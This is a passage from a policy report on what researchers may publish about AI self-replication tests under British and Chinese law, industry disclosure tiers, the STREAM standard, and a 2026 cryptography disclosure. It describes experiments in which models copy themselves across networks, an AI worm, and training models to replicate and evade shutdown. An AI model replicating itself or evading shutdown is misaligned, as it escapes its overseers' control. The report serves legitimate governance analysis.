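Section 3A applies to publication itself. It is an offence to supply an "article", which includes any program or electronic data, believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The supplier need not want the crime to happen, which makes the offence broader than the EU's rule on hacking tools. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether someone made the article mainly for crime and whether it has legitimate users, which protects suppliers of many ordinary security tools.

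The replication scores raise no real problem because they are not a tool. A general-purpose harness like the ones Palisade used would probably be safe too, since programmers use such software every day. The risk is higher for a specialised harness like the Toronto-led group's worm. If the team wrote in its paper that criminals would probably adopt the code, a prosecutor could quote that sentence as evidence of what the team believed. Researchers who describe the danger candidly might therefore face more legal risk than those who say nothing. Warning that misuse is possible is different from believing that it is likely, but no British court has applied this distinction to AI research.

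The same section could apply to modified weights, because a weight file is electronic data. Weights the team trained specifically to break into servers and spread would be harder to defend as a tool with ordinary uses than a harness for general programming would be. The team could point to its scientific purpose and to the right to free expression, which British courts must take into account, but the Act contains no defence for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. Such a defence might not cover someone who publishes a model trained to attack.

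## What may a researcher publish under Chinese rules?

No Chinese law deals specifically with publishing AI evaluations. A researcher in China can publish the scores of a replication test much as an American or a European can, and Fudan University has published much more than scores. The legal risk rises when a paper contains an unpatched software flaw, a tool for exploiting one, or a state secret. Draft export rules could also restrict new harnesses and modified weights. The government behind these rules wants Chinese models to spread around the world but also wants to keep the technology under control.

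### Openness and control

Xi Jinping set out both aims at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. According to the official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", then called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before and published its weights ten days later, so some foreign observers took the speech as a firm commitment to open models.

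Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they misread it. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 development plan, written before large language models existed, and China's rules on generative AI commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so they evidently found those risks acceptable, but we can infer little from this about how they will treat the next model.

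Xi also warned about "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk specifically for AI. But "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and Arcesati doubts that the leadership shares the worries of foreign AI safety researchers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may release.

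Officials were already considering such rules. Earlier in July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release.

### Why the releases continue, and what could end them

China supports open models partly because it is short of chips. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power. A company that lacks the chips to serve millions of users loses less by letting them run the model on their own machines. Developers elsewhere then improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Ministries, banks and the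 armed forces can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off their access.

Chinese developers have their own reasons to release models openly. A manager at Zhipu, now Z.AI, said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company, so an open release is the only way into that market. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond DeepSeek* that researchers gain standing abroad by releasing their work, but warn that government support, which has helped a great deal, may not last. Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to release its strongest models openly, and The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes laboratories as evenly divided.

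Webster considers what might change Beijing's mind. He thinks dissidents are unlikely to use open models to organise against the Communist Party, a scenario foreigners often suggest, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach people. An open model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos is a more plausible trigger, since criminals could use it against Chinese systems and other countries would blame China for the damage. A demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen is also more plausible, although officials might respond by requiring filtered training data instead of closed weights.

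Chinese officials may also think they have time. If American models are about six months ahead, Americans should encounter any new danger first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This plan is reasonable for a danger that appears suddenly in the strongest model, but it works less well for dangers that come from a better harness, because someone could build that harness for a model that is already public.

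Some Chinese scholars want rules in place before anything goes wrong. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a meeting held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Huang Li, whom Cheung and Wang also cite, would forbid the release of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The criterion about computer flaws is far too broad, because almost any model that programs well can find some.

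### The rules that could reach an evaluation paper

| Rule | Status | Does it cover tests of AI models? | What it could restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability regulation, 2021 | Binding | Yes, if the test finds a flaw in a software or hardware product; it might also cover flaws in the AI model | Details of flaws, tools for exploiting them, sharing with foreigners |
| State-secrets and data laws | Binding | Only if the project or its data is secret or officially important | Any part of the paper, including scores |
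| Technology export catalogue | Draft, with a registration duty already in force | It might, if the work produces a listed technology | Harnesses, detailed methods, modified weights |
| Research-ethics measures, 2023 | Binding | They might, especially when a team strengthens a model | The experiment, and so indirectly the paper |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | No, unless the team offers the public a service | A public demonstration |

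#### Software flaws

The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The regulations encourage independent researchers to report flaws but set them no deadline.

It does restrict publication. Researchers may not disclose a flaw before the product's supplier has a fix. If they think earlier disclosure is necessary, they must consult the supplier and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case before disclosure. When they publish, they must include the fix or some other protection. They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger networks. They also may not share undisclosed flaws with any foreign organisation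 or person except the product's supplier.

These limits would not affect most replication tests. Palisade, for example, planted the weaknesses in web applications it had written itself, so it had no outside supplier to wait for. But a Chinese team that repeated Epoch AI's Firefox experiment couldn't tell the British AI Security Institute or a co-author in Singapore about an unpublished flaw, though it could tell Mozilla, which supplies the browser. This prevents tiered disclosure in which vetted foreign researchers see the details early.

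It is less clear whether a weakness in a model is a "vulnerability". The regulation covers software, and officials already apply the term to AI. In 2025 China's computer emergency response centre organised a public test of 15 AI products and counted 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models. If a way around an open-weight model's refusals counts, the rule about publishing a fix alongside the vulnerability becomes very hard to follow, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. An ability to self-replicate doesn't fit the definition well, since the model is working as designed.

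Officials have enforced the reporting duty. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

Under criminal law, supplying programs made specially for breaking into computers can also bring up to three years in prison, or seven in the most serious cases. Publishing a general-purpose harness would be fairly safe legally, but publishing one like the Toronto-led group's worm might not be.

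#### Secrets and data

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, comes closest to prepublication review. It requires public institutions to check information for secrets before releasing it, and many universities have authors submit papers for such a check. Reviewers look for classified information rather than dangerous ideas, so an experiment on a public Qwen model using the university's own computers should pass, while a test of a military agent would not. The law also protects "work secrets", which are unclassified matters whose disclosure would harm an institution's work. This category is vague enough that a cautious reviewer can easily use it to reject a paper.

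Under the Data Security Law of 2021, "important data" is data that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked, and nobody may send it abroad without a security assessment. A 2024 rule eased this restriction by letting researchers assume that their data is not important unless officials have told them it is or published a notice that covers it. Replication scores and transcripts from a simulated network are therefore very unlikely to qualify, but records of an agent probing a real power company's network easily could.

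#### Export controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. According to CSET, the Georgetown research group that translated the July 2025 edition, some of these technologies may not be exported under any circumstances, and a longer list is restricted. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), and gave the public until November 15 to comment.

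Two of the proposed entries cover technology close to dangerous capability research. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure as the reason and spoke of keeping AI under human control.

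The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so a Chinese team could reuse the harness design that Fudan published. It is less clear whether a team may publish its own new method for the first time. Under American export rules, a decision to publish removes most controls, but under European rules it generally does not. The Chinese draft seems closer to the European approach because it excludes only technology that is "already" public. A researcher could answer that a free paper is not an export, because China's regulation on technology trade defines an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation.

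That argument is weaker for code and weights. The ministry has promised automatic licences, issued more or less on request, to companies and others who open-source AI technology, which implies that it regards a free release as an export. A licence makes sense only for technology on the restricted list, because nothing on the prohibited list may be exported. If the draft becomes final, a Chinese team that built an AI worm could probably publish its success rates but not its code. A team with a new tool for finding flaws would have to apply for a licence and would probably get it quickly.

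Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the proposed technologies must register before exporting them. This duty began on the day of the announcement and covers licensing a technology for use abroad. An open-source licence arguably counts, since it lets anyone use the technology, including people abroad. The registration form suits a sale better than an upload, because exporters must state the recipient, the destination country and the price. Even so, DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to an October 22 post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

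Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that a separate entry in the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but exempts those already released and offers automatic licences for later open releases. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have needed a licence. A model's size does not reliably indicate the danger that replication tests measure. The Qwen model that copied itself through three countries in Palisade's experiment has only 27 billion parameters. This entry would not cover modified weights of that size, but the entry on malicious code might still apply if the team had trained the model to write such code.

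AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through an API, a website or an app. The American government took the opposite position in June, when it treated foreigners' use of two hosted Claude models as an export. Beijing is more concerned about the transfer of the technology itself. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

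The proposal hasn't stopped developers from releasing capable models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that the weights of GLM-5.3 were public while the ministries were still collecting comments. For now the draft favours openness, but it would let officials require a real review of open releases by withdrawing the automatic licences, or ban a release by moving an entry to the prohibited list.

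#### Ethics review and the generative AI measures

China's 2023 research-ethics rules, which also govern sensitive biology, apply to computer science when a project may raise ethical risks for public order, health or the environment. Seven kinds of work need a second review by outside experts, including developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. Testing a released model on an isolated network hardly counts as developing such a system. Training a model to replicate and evade shutdown might count, if the university's ethics committee read the rule broadly. The committee rules on the experiment and has no specific power over the paper, but if it blocks the experiment, there are no results to publish.

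The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, also from 2023, are the best-known Chinese AI rules but the least relevant here. They govern services offered to the public in China, whose providers may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They expressly exempt universities, research institutes and companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A team that offered its modified model through a public chat page would lose that exemption. The measures don't specify whether posting a weight file counts as a "service", and it is not obviously one.

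### The safety framework and the unwritten AI law

China's most direct official statement about self-replication is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force. The national standards committee for cybersecurity published it in September 2024. It lists among future risks that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. Version 2.0 followed a year later and includes preventing loss of control among its principles. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Version 2.0 also covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and its technical measures include kill switches.

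Version 2.0 warns that products built on a flawed open base model inherit its flaws, and that open release makes it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. It favours a safer open-source ecosystem, in which developers and the communities that share models take more responsibility for security, and it doesn't recommend closing the weights.

The framework's recommendations bind no one until a law, ministry rule or compulsory standard adopts them, as has happened with the labelling of AI-generated content. No such requirement covers replication tests, so a laboratory can ignore the framework's advice on loss of control without breaking the law. Even a mandatory kill switch would be of little use on downloaded weights, because whoever runs them can remove it.

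A general AI law might change this, but China doesn't have one. The cabinet listed a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then in 2025 promised only to advance legislative work on AI. An article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety oversight but sets no rules for evaluators. The "Model Law" that foreign commentators often quote is a proposal by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

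On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the "whole life cycle" of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The agency published no text with the announcement that would tell researchers what they may release. "Whole life cycle" could include testing before release, which the generative AI measures largely don't cover, or it could mean more standards for companies' products.

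In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the leadership's priorities, but its essays create no legal duties.

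### What Chinese institutions do

Chinese laboratories have so far been at least as open as foreign ones, with Fudan's full harness design as the clearest example.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025 and then tested a range of models against it. Under the framework, developers can release models in the green zone with ordinary precautions, should add stronger safeguards and control deployment for those in the yellow zone, and should suspend development or deployment of those in the red zone. The tests covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model reached the red zone. For self-replication, most models were in the green zone and some reasoning models were in the yellow.

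Fudan had announced a few months earlier that AI had already passed the "red line" of self-replication. The two institutions are in the same city and tested some of the same model families, but they define "red line" differently. Fudan counted a model as crossing the line if it could copy itself at all when told to, whereas the Laboratory also considers where people would use the model and who might misuse it. The Laboratory's definition is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, but Fudan's is easier for an outsider to check because it depends only on whether the model can produce a working copy.

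Developers also limit what their models can do. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that programs well can apparently work out much of what the missing material would have taught it, and the same is probably true of self-replication, which depends on ordinary command-line skills. Still, Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that computer security customers care about, and did so before publishing the weights, when the choice could still make a difference.

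In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments, promising to test their models for serious risks. The commitments don't require them to publish results in any particular detail. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with vetted security partners, which is so far a more concrete example of restraint than anything in the commitments.

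### Limits that no rule spells out

Beyond the written law, we can only infer what a researcher may publish. Chinese officials can stop a publication without a specific rule, as they did with research on the origin of Covid-19 in 2020, and the terms "state secret" and "national security" are broad enough for them to justify this afterwards. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the Commerce Ministry's meetings in July raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. No such offence exists yet, but a researcher who shares an unpublished harness with a foreign laboratory has reason to worry about one.

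The Fudan papers suggest that researchers can publish alarming results, even about Chinese products, since Alibaba's Qwen models were among the best at copying themselves. The *Qiushi* essay probably makes such work safer politically, because the Party's journal now publishes similar warnings. A paper that traced a real attack on a hospital or a foreign government to a Chinese open-weight model would be much riskier for its authors. Webster expects such an attack to damage China's reputation, and officials might well try to control the account of it before changing any rule about weights.

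## How do laboratories, institutes and journals decide what to withhold?

In the United States, Europe and China, the law leaves most decisions about a replication paper to its authors. They rely on custom, voluntary standards and website rules, most of which concern other kinds of research.

### From GPT-2 to written recommendations

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest, 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August, and gave a few outside research groups early access. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.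 The delay gave researchers some time to study the model, but withholding it could work only until somebody else built the same thing.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and charities, issued six recommendations on publishing risky AI research. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms openly and report them in their papers. It asked research leaders to consider those harms early in a project and commend staff who pointed them out. It asked conferences to make such discussion part of peer review and set up a separate process for judging a paper's risks. The recommendations cover who should consider harm and when, but they give little help to a team deciding what to leave out of a paper.

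### Three tiers for biology evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published more specific guidance for AI tests related to biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of an evaluation by who should see them. The tiers reflect the member companies' early thinking.

| Tier | Contents | Recipients |
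|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question and field, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations | Everyone |
| Trusted networks | Full descriptions of who might cause harm and how, detailed methods, detailed analysis of results, ways of enhancing the model | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens |
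| Private | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets | The developer, and others who need the information for a decision, such as the evaluator or a national security agency |

Many of these items can change tier depending on what the evaluators find. Some experts want more openness when a developer says that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and fewer details would be dangerous to publish. If a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little more than an overall risk level. This keeps dangerous details secret, but it also lets a company say little about the models that the public has most reason to question.

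The Forum says evaluators may name a vulnerable model that is already public, since outside experts can then work on the problem. But in the same document it advises against naming any model with an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. The open-weight models that evaluators test often meet both conditions, so the advice is hard to follow.

The experts also disagreed about elicitation. Many wanted evaluators to publish how they had enhanced a model, for instance through fine-tuning or a harness, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put those details in the middle tier. It suggests that evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent, or general principles such as giving the model tools. Publishing the hours would help readers interpret a score, since a result that took two people an afternoon is quite different from one that took a team six months,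 and it would give attackers little help.

### The STREAM reporting standard

The drafters of *STREAM (ChemBio)* started from what a reader needs in order to judge a test. They consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria, in six groups:

1. the threat that the test concerns, the scores that would show a model has or lacks the ability, and a sample task
2. how the evaluators built and graded the test
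3. the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation
4. the model's results, with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
5. how people perform on the same test, or another point of comparison
6. what the evaluators conclude, what would prove them wrong, and whether anyone disagreed

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The grade covers only the reporting, so a company can score well by describing a poor test honestly.

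Evaluators may leave out sensitive details without losing points if they give those details to an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement for the report. They can also black out parts of the text. One of the drafters' examples is a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps redacted. Readers can still see roughly how long each missing passage is and that the question is about average difficulty for the test. This lets them judge how demanding the question is without giving them instructions they could follow.

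### Would either work for self-replication tests?

STREAM expects that extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly easy. The Forum's tiers cover only biology. The table applies both STREAM and the tiers, by analogy, to the six items a replication team might publish.

| Item | Forum tier, by analogy | What STREAM would ask for in public |
|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | Public, unless it confirms a specific new danger | The conclusion and the evidence for it |
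| Scores | Public in summary | Scores, number of runs and uncertainty |
| Task descriptions | Harmless examples public, the rest for trusted networks | One example, redacted if necessary, and the number of tasks |
| Transcripts | Probably trusted networks | A sample answer, redacted if necessary |
| Harness | Trusted networks, with only effort and general principles public | A description of the elicitation |
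| Modified weights | Not covered, but private at most | Nothing |

Most of STREAM's criteria would also suit tests of whether a model can copy itself. For the human comparison, an experienced administrator could install the same model by hand. The rule on uncertainty would prevent the common mistake of treating a handful of failures as strong evidence that a model can't copy itself. A model that fails all ten of its trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A few criteria would need changing. For example, STREAM includes a criterion on how long evaluators had to interpret the results before the model's release, which has little relevance for a university testing a model that came out last year.

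The Forum's tiers would need revising because they reserve detailed analysis of results for trusted networks. Under them, ordinary readers would not have seen the tables that revealed Zhang and colleagues' overstatements. A replication team should publish its full results by stage and by model, even if it withholds the harness.

The Forum would share a specific weakness more widely after a fix or after a set period, for example twelve months. Developers can't fix weights that others have already downloaded, so only the set period would apply to them. The delay could still help, because within a year ordinary open models might do unaided what the harness had made possible, and publishing the harness would then add much less risk.

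A university team would also have to build its own trusted network, because the Forum's members are large companies. Universities, nonprofits and a government institute ran most of the replication tests. For its worm, the Toronto-led team improvised a system similar to the tiers.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A much larger case of tiered disclosure involves cryptography. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

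OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the algorithms affected by their cryptography research, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Neither they nor the government would say whether the findings break an algorithm completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

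The laboratories told the American government first. VandeHei reports that the laboratories and the Trump administration began talking in the summer, and that the companies informed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. They also consulted officials about what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The public learned of it on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use.

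The British centre then did roughly what STREAM asks of an independent party. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms. The public usually learns less than this when a company keeps a result secret, although Whitehouse didn't explain how the centre had checked the discovery.

Withholding the details was probably right, because defenders can act without them. The remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards, whichever algorithm is weak, and both companies plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027. An organisation with many systems would still want to know which to replace first. A self-replication finding has no such single remedy, so a bare warning may not be enough.

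#### The cost of saying little

The secrecy left what Johnson describes as an "information vacuum", which filled with rumours, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against post-quantum methods, and the NSA did not make clear whether its warning referred to that research.

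Insiders who knew of the findings in advance could also have sold bitcoin before the price fell. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes employees' vague hints on social media and researchers who said they had seen the findings. None of the press reports alleges that anyone traded on this knowledge, but a small circle that shares market-moving secrets for months needs rules against doing so.

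In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other findings in detail. One was an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other was a new attack on a deliberately reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected a system in production. The company was therefore willing to publish details when there was nothing to patch, but not when real systems were at stake.

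#### The request to pause

The government also asked the laboratories to pause the research itself. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. According to the sources, Anthropic had held off since October and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

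The same sources say the NSA is considering three measures. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

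Letting the NSA see findings first would create a conflict of interest. The agency helps protect American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, and unpublished weaknesses are useful for breaking them. It might reasonably want to keep a finding secret for longer than the owners of vulnerable systems would like.

#### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when engineers need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that no one can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. If legitimate researchers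 slow down, adversaries may still find the same weaknesses. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Her distinction between limiting disclosure and limiting discovery is sound and also applies to replication research. A team can test a model thoroughly and still keep its harness private. Disclosure and discovery are harder to separate in practice, because a laboratory has to guard whatever it finds. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, a risk that wouldn't exist if the research hadn't been done. A pause would be most useful if rivals were far behind and defenders could use the time. Large organisations take years to replace their cryptography, so a pause of a few months would achieve little if other laboratories were close to the same result.

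The companies cited Goldwasser approvingly in their statement, although, if Reuters' sources are right, both had already paused.

### What private discretion can hide

Companies have other reasons to keep safety research private, some of them less respectable. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on an online forum, calls the practice "safety hoarding". A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to keep to itself a technique that will help it comply with future laws before its competitors can. It may also not want to publicise a problem it hasn't solved or a remedy it finds too expensive to use.

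The essay's evidence is mostly anecdotal and dates from 2025 or earlier. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. But Leo Gao, who also worked there, said most such research was published. At Google DeepMind, the *Financial Times* reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former researchers said the company was especially cautious about publishing results that might make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Anthropic staff told the essay's author that they were generally free to publish but weighed the benefits against the effort.

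The author thinks that ordinary causes, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work. That seems right, but the public can't tell whether a company withheld a finding because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Other industries give some grounds for suspicion. STREAM cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

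Secrecy can also directly make AI less safe. One company may release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer, and outside researchers may spend months repeating work that laboratories have already done. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities, including autonomy. The agreement helps those companies but does little for a university or a hospital. It also doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer, which would be among the most useful things to share.

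One proposal is to let auditors inspect a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. They could at least report whether the company was withholding something important. Someone would still have to choose the auditor, and a company that pays for its own audit can usually find a sympathetic one.

### When detail adds risk but no evidence

The best defence of withholding some material is that readers can judge a replication result without it. They need the number of runs, the refusals, the stage at which each run failed, the condition of the target machines and the effort spent on elicitation. A polished harness adds much less to their confidence, especially if a competent outsider has already run it, but it saves an attacker a lot of work.

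Some claims are easier for outsiders to verify than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is very easy to check. Anthropic's attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster, like the one on AES, is much harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts may still have to check that the theorem matches the claimed result.

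Self-replication is relatively easy to verify, because a copy either runs on the other machine or it doesn't. An outside institute could set up a network, supervise the team as it runs its harness there, and count the working copies. The team could then publish that count without sharing its code. The institute could also choose the targets, which would answer the objection that the team had made them too easy.

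This would work only for teams that an institute has time to help. Researchers who want to build on the harness, for example to develop a detector, would still need access to the code itself.

### Preprint servers, conferences, journals and hosting sites

Authors who decide to publish meet few obstacles. Most AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free website for research papers. Its moderators check that a submission is a scholarly work in a suitable subject, but they don't assess whether someone could misuse it. If the authors later withdraw a paper, the earlier versions stay online. bioRxiv, the main equivalent for biology, does screen submissions for material that might endanger health or biosecurity.

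The large AI conferences ask authors to think about harm but rarely tell them what to remove. NeurIPS makes authors complete a checklist that covers harmful uses and safeguards for any data or model with a high risk of misuse. Authors can generally keep their code private without being rejected for it, unless the code is central to the paper. ICML requires a statement on the work's wider impact, but has let authors state in a stock sentence that nothing needs special mention. Reviewers can refer a paper for ethical review, and in 2020 NeurIPS reportedly rejected four submissions on ethical grounds. Even rejection has limited effect, since the paper is often on arXiv before the reviewers read it.

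In principle, journals have claimed a stronger role. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that if a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it. The American policy of July 2026 adds only advice, and few replication studies depend on a journal anyway.

Sites that host code and weights have more power over the material that is easiest to use. In March 2021, GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, removed a researcher's working attack code for Microsoft's email software while criminals were exploiting the same flaws. Many security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then changed its rules to allow code that serves both research and attacks, but reserved the right to restrict it if people are using it in an ongoing, damaging attack campaign.

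Hugging Face lets a team approve each person who asks to download its model, so a team could use the site for tiered disclosure. Hugging Face also removes some models itself. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTube creator had trained on posts from an abusive forum, but more than a thousand people had already downloaded it. The site still hosts many models that people have trained to stop refusing harmful requests.

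As far as is publicly known, arXiv, the major AI conferences, GitHub and Hugging Face have never refused or removed a self-replication study or its code. The Toronto-led team itself chose not to post its worm's code. If the team had posted the code on GitHub, the site's rules would probably have let it stay up until criminals began to use it.

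## How does rivalry between the United States and China affect restraint?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the strongest closed ones are American, so a rule on open models would affect the two countries differently. A ban on releasing weights would hurt Chinese developers most. A ban on publishing test results would mainly spare Chinese products from criticism. A ban on publishing harnesses would deny some free model improvements to Chinese developers, but also to attackers.

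Hedlin warns that if Washington proposed safety rules for open-weight models without having strong open models of its own, China might see "a pretext for kneecapping China's AI industry". If both countries had leading open models, they would give up comparable things by accepting limits, which should make it easier to agree. That seems right, although American companies that made money from open models would then have their own reasons to resist limits.

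The two governments also can't make equally firm promises. Chinese officials can order a university not to publish, as they did with research on the origin of Covid-19. The First Amendment prevents American officials from doing this in most cases. The US government could offer to restrain its own laboratories and perhaps the researchers it funds, but a private group like Palisade could still publish.

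### Restricting or allowing publication

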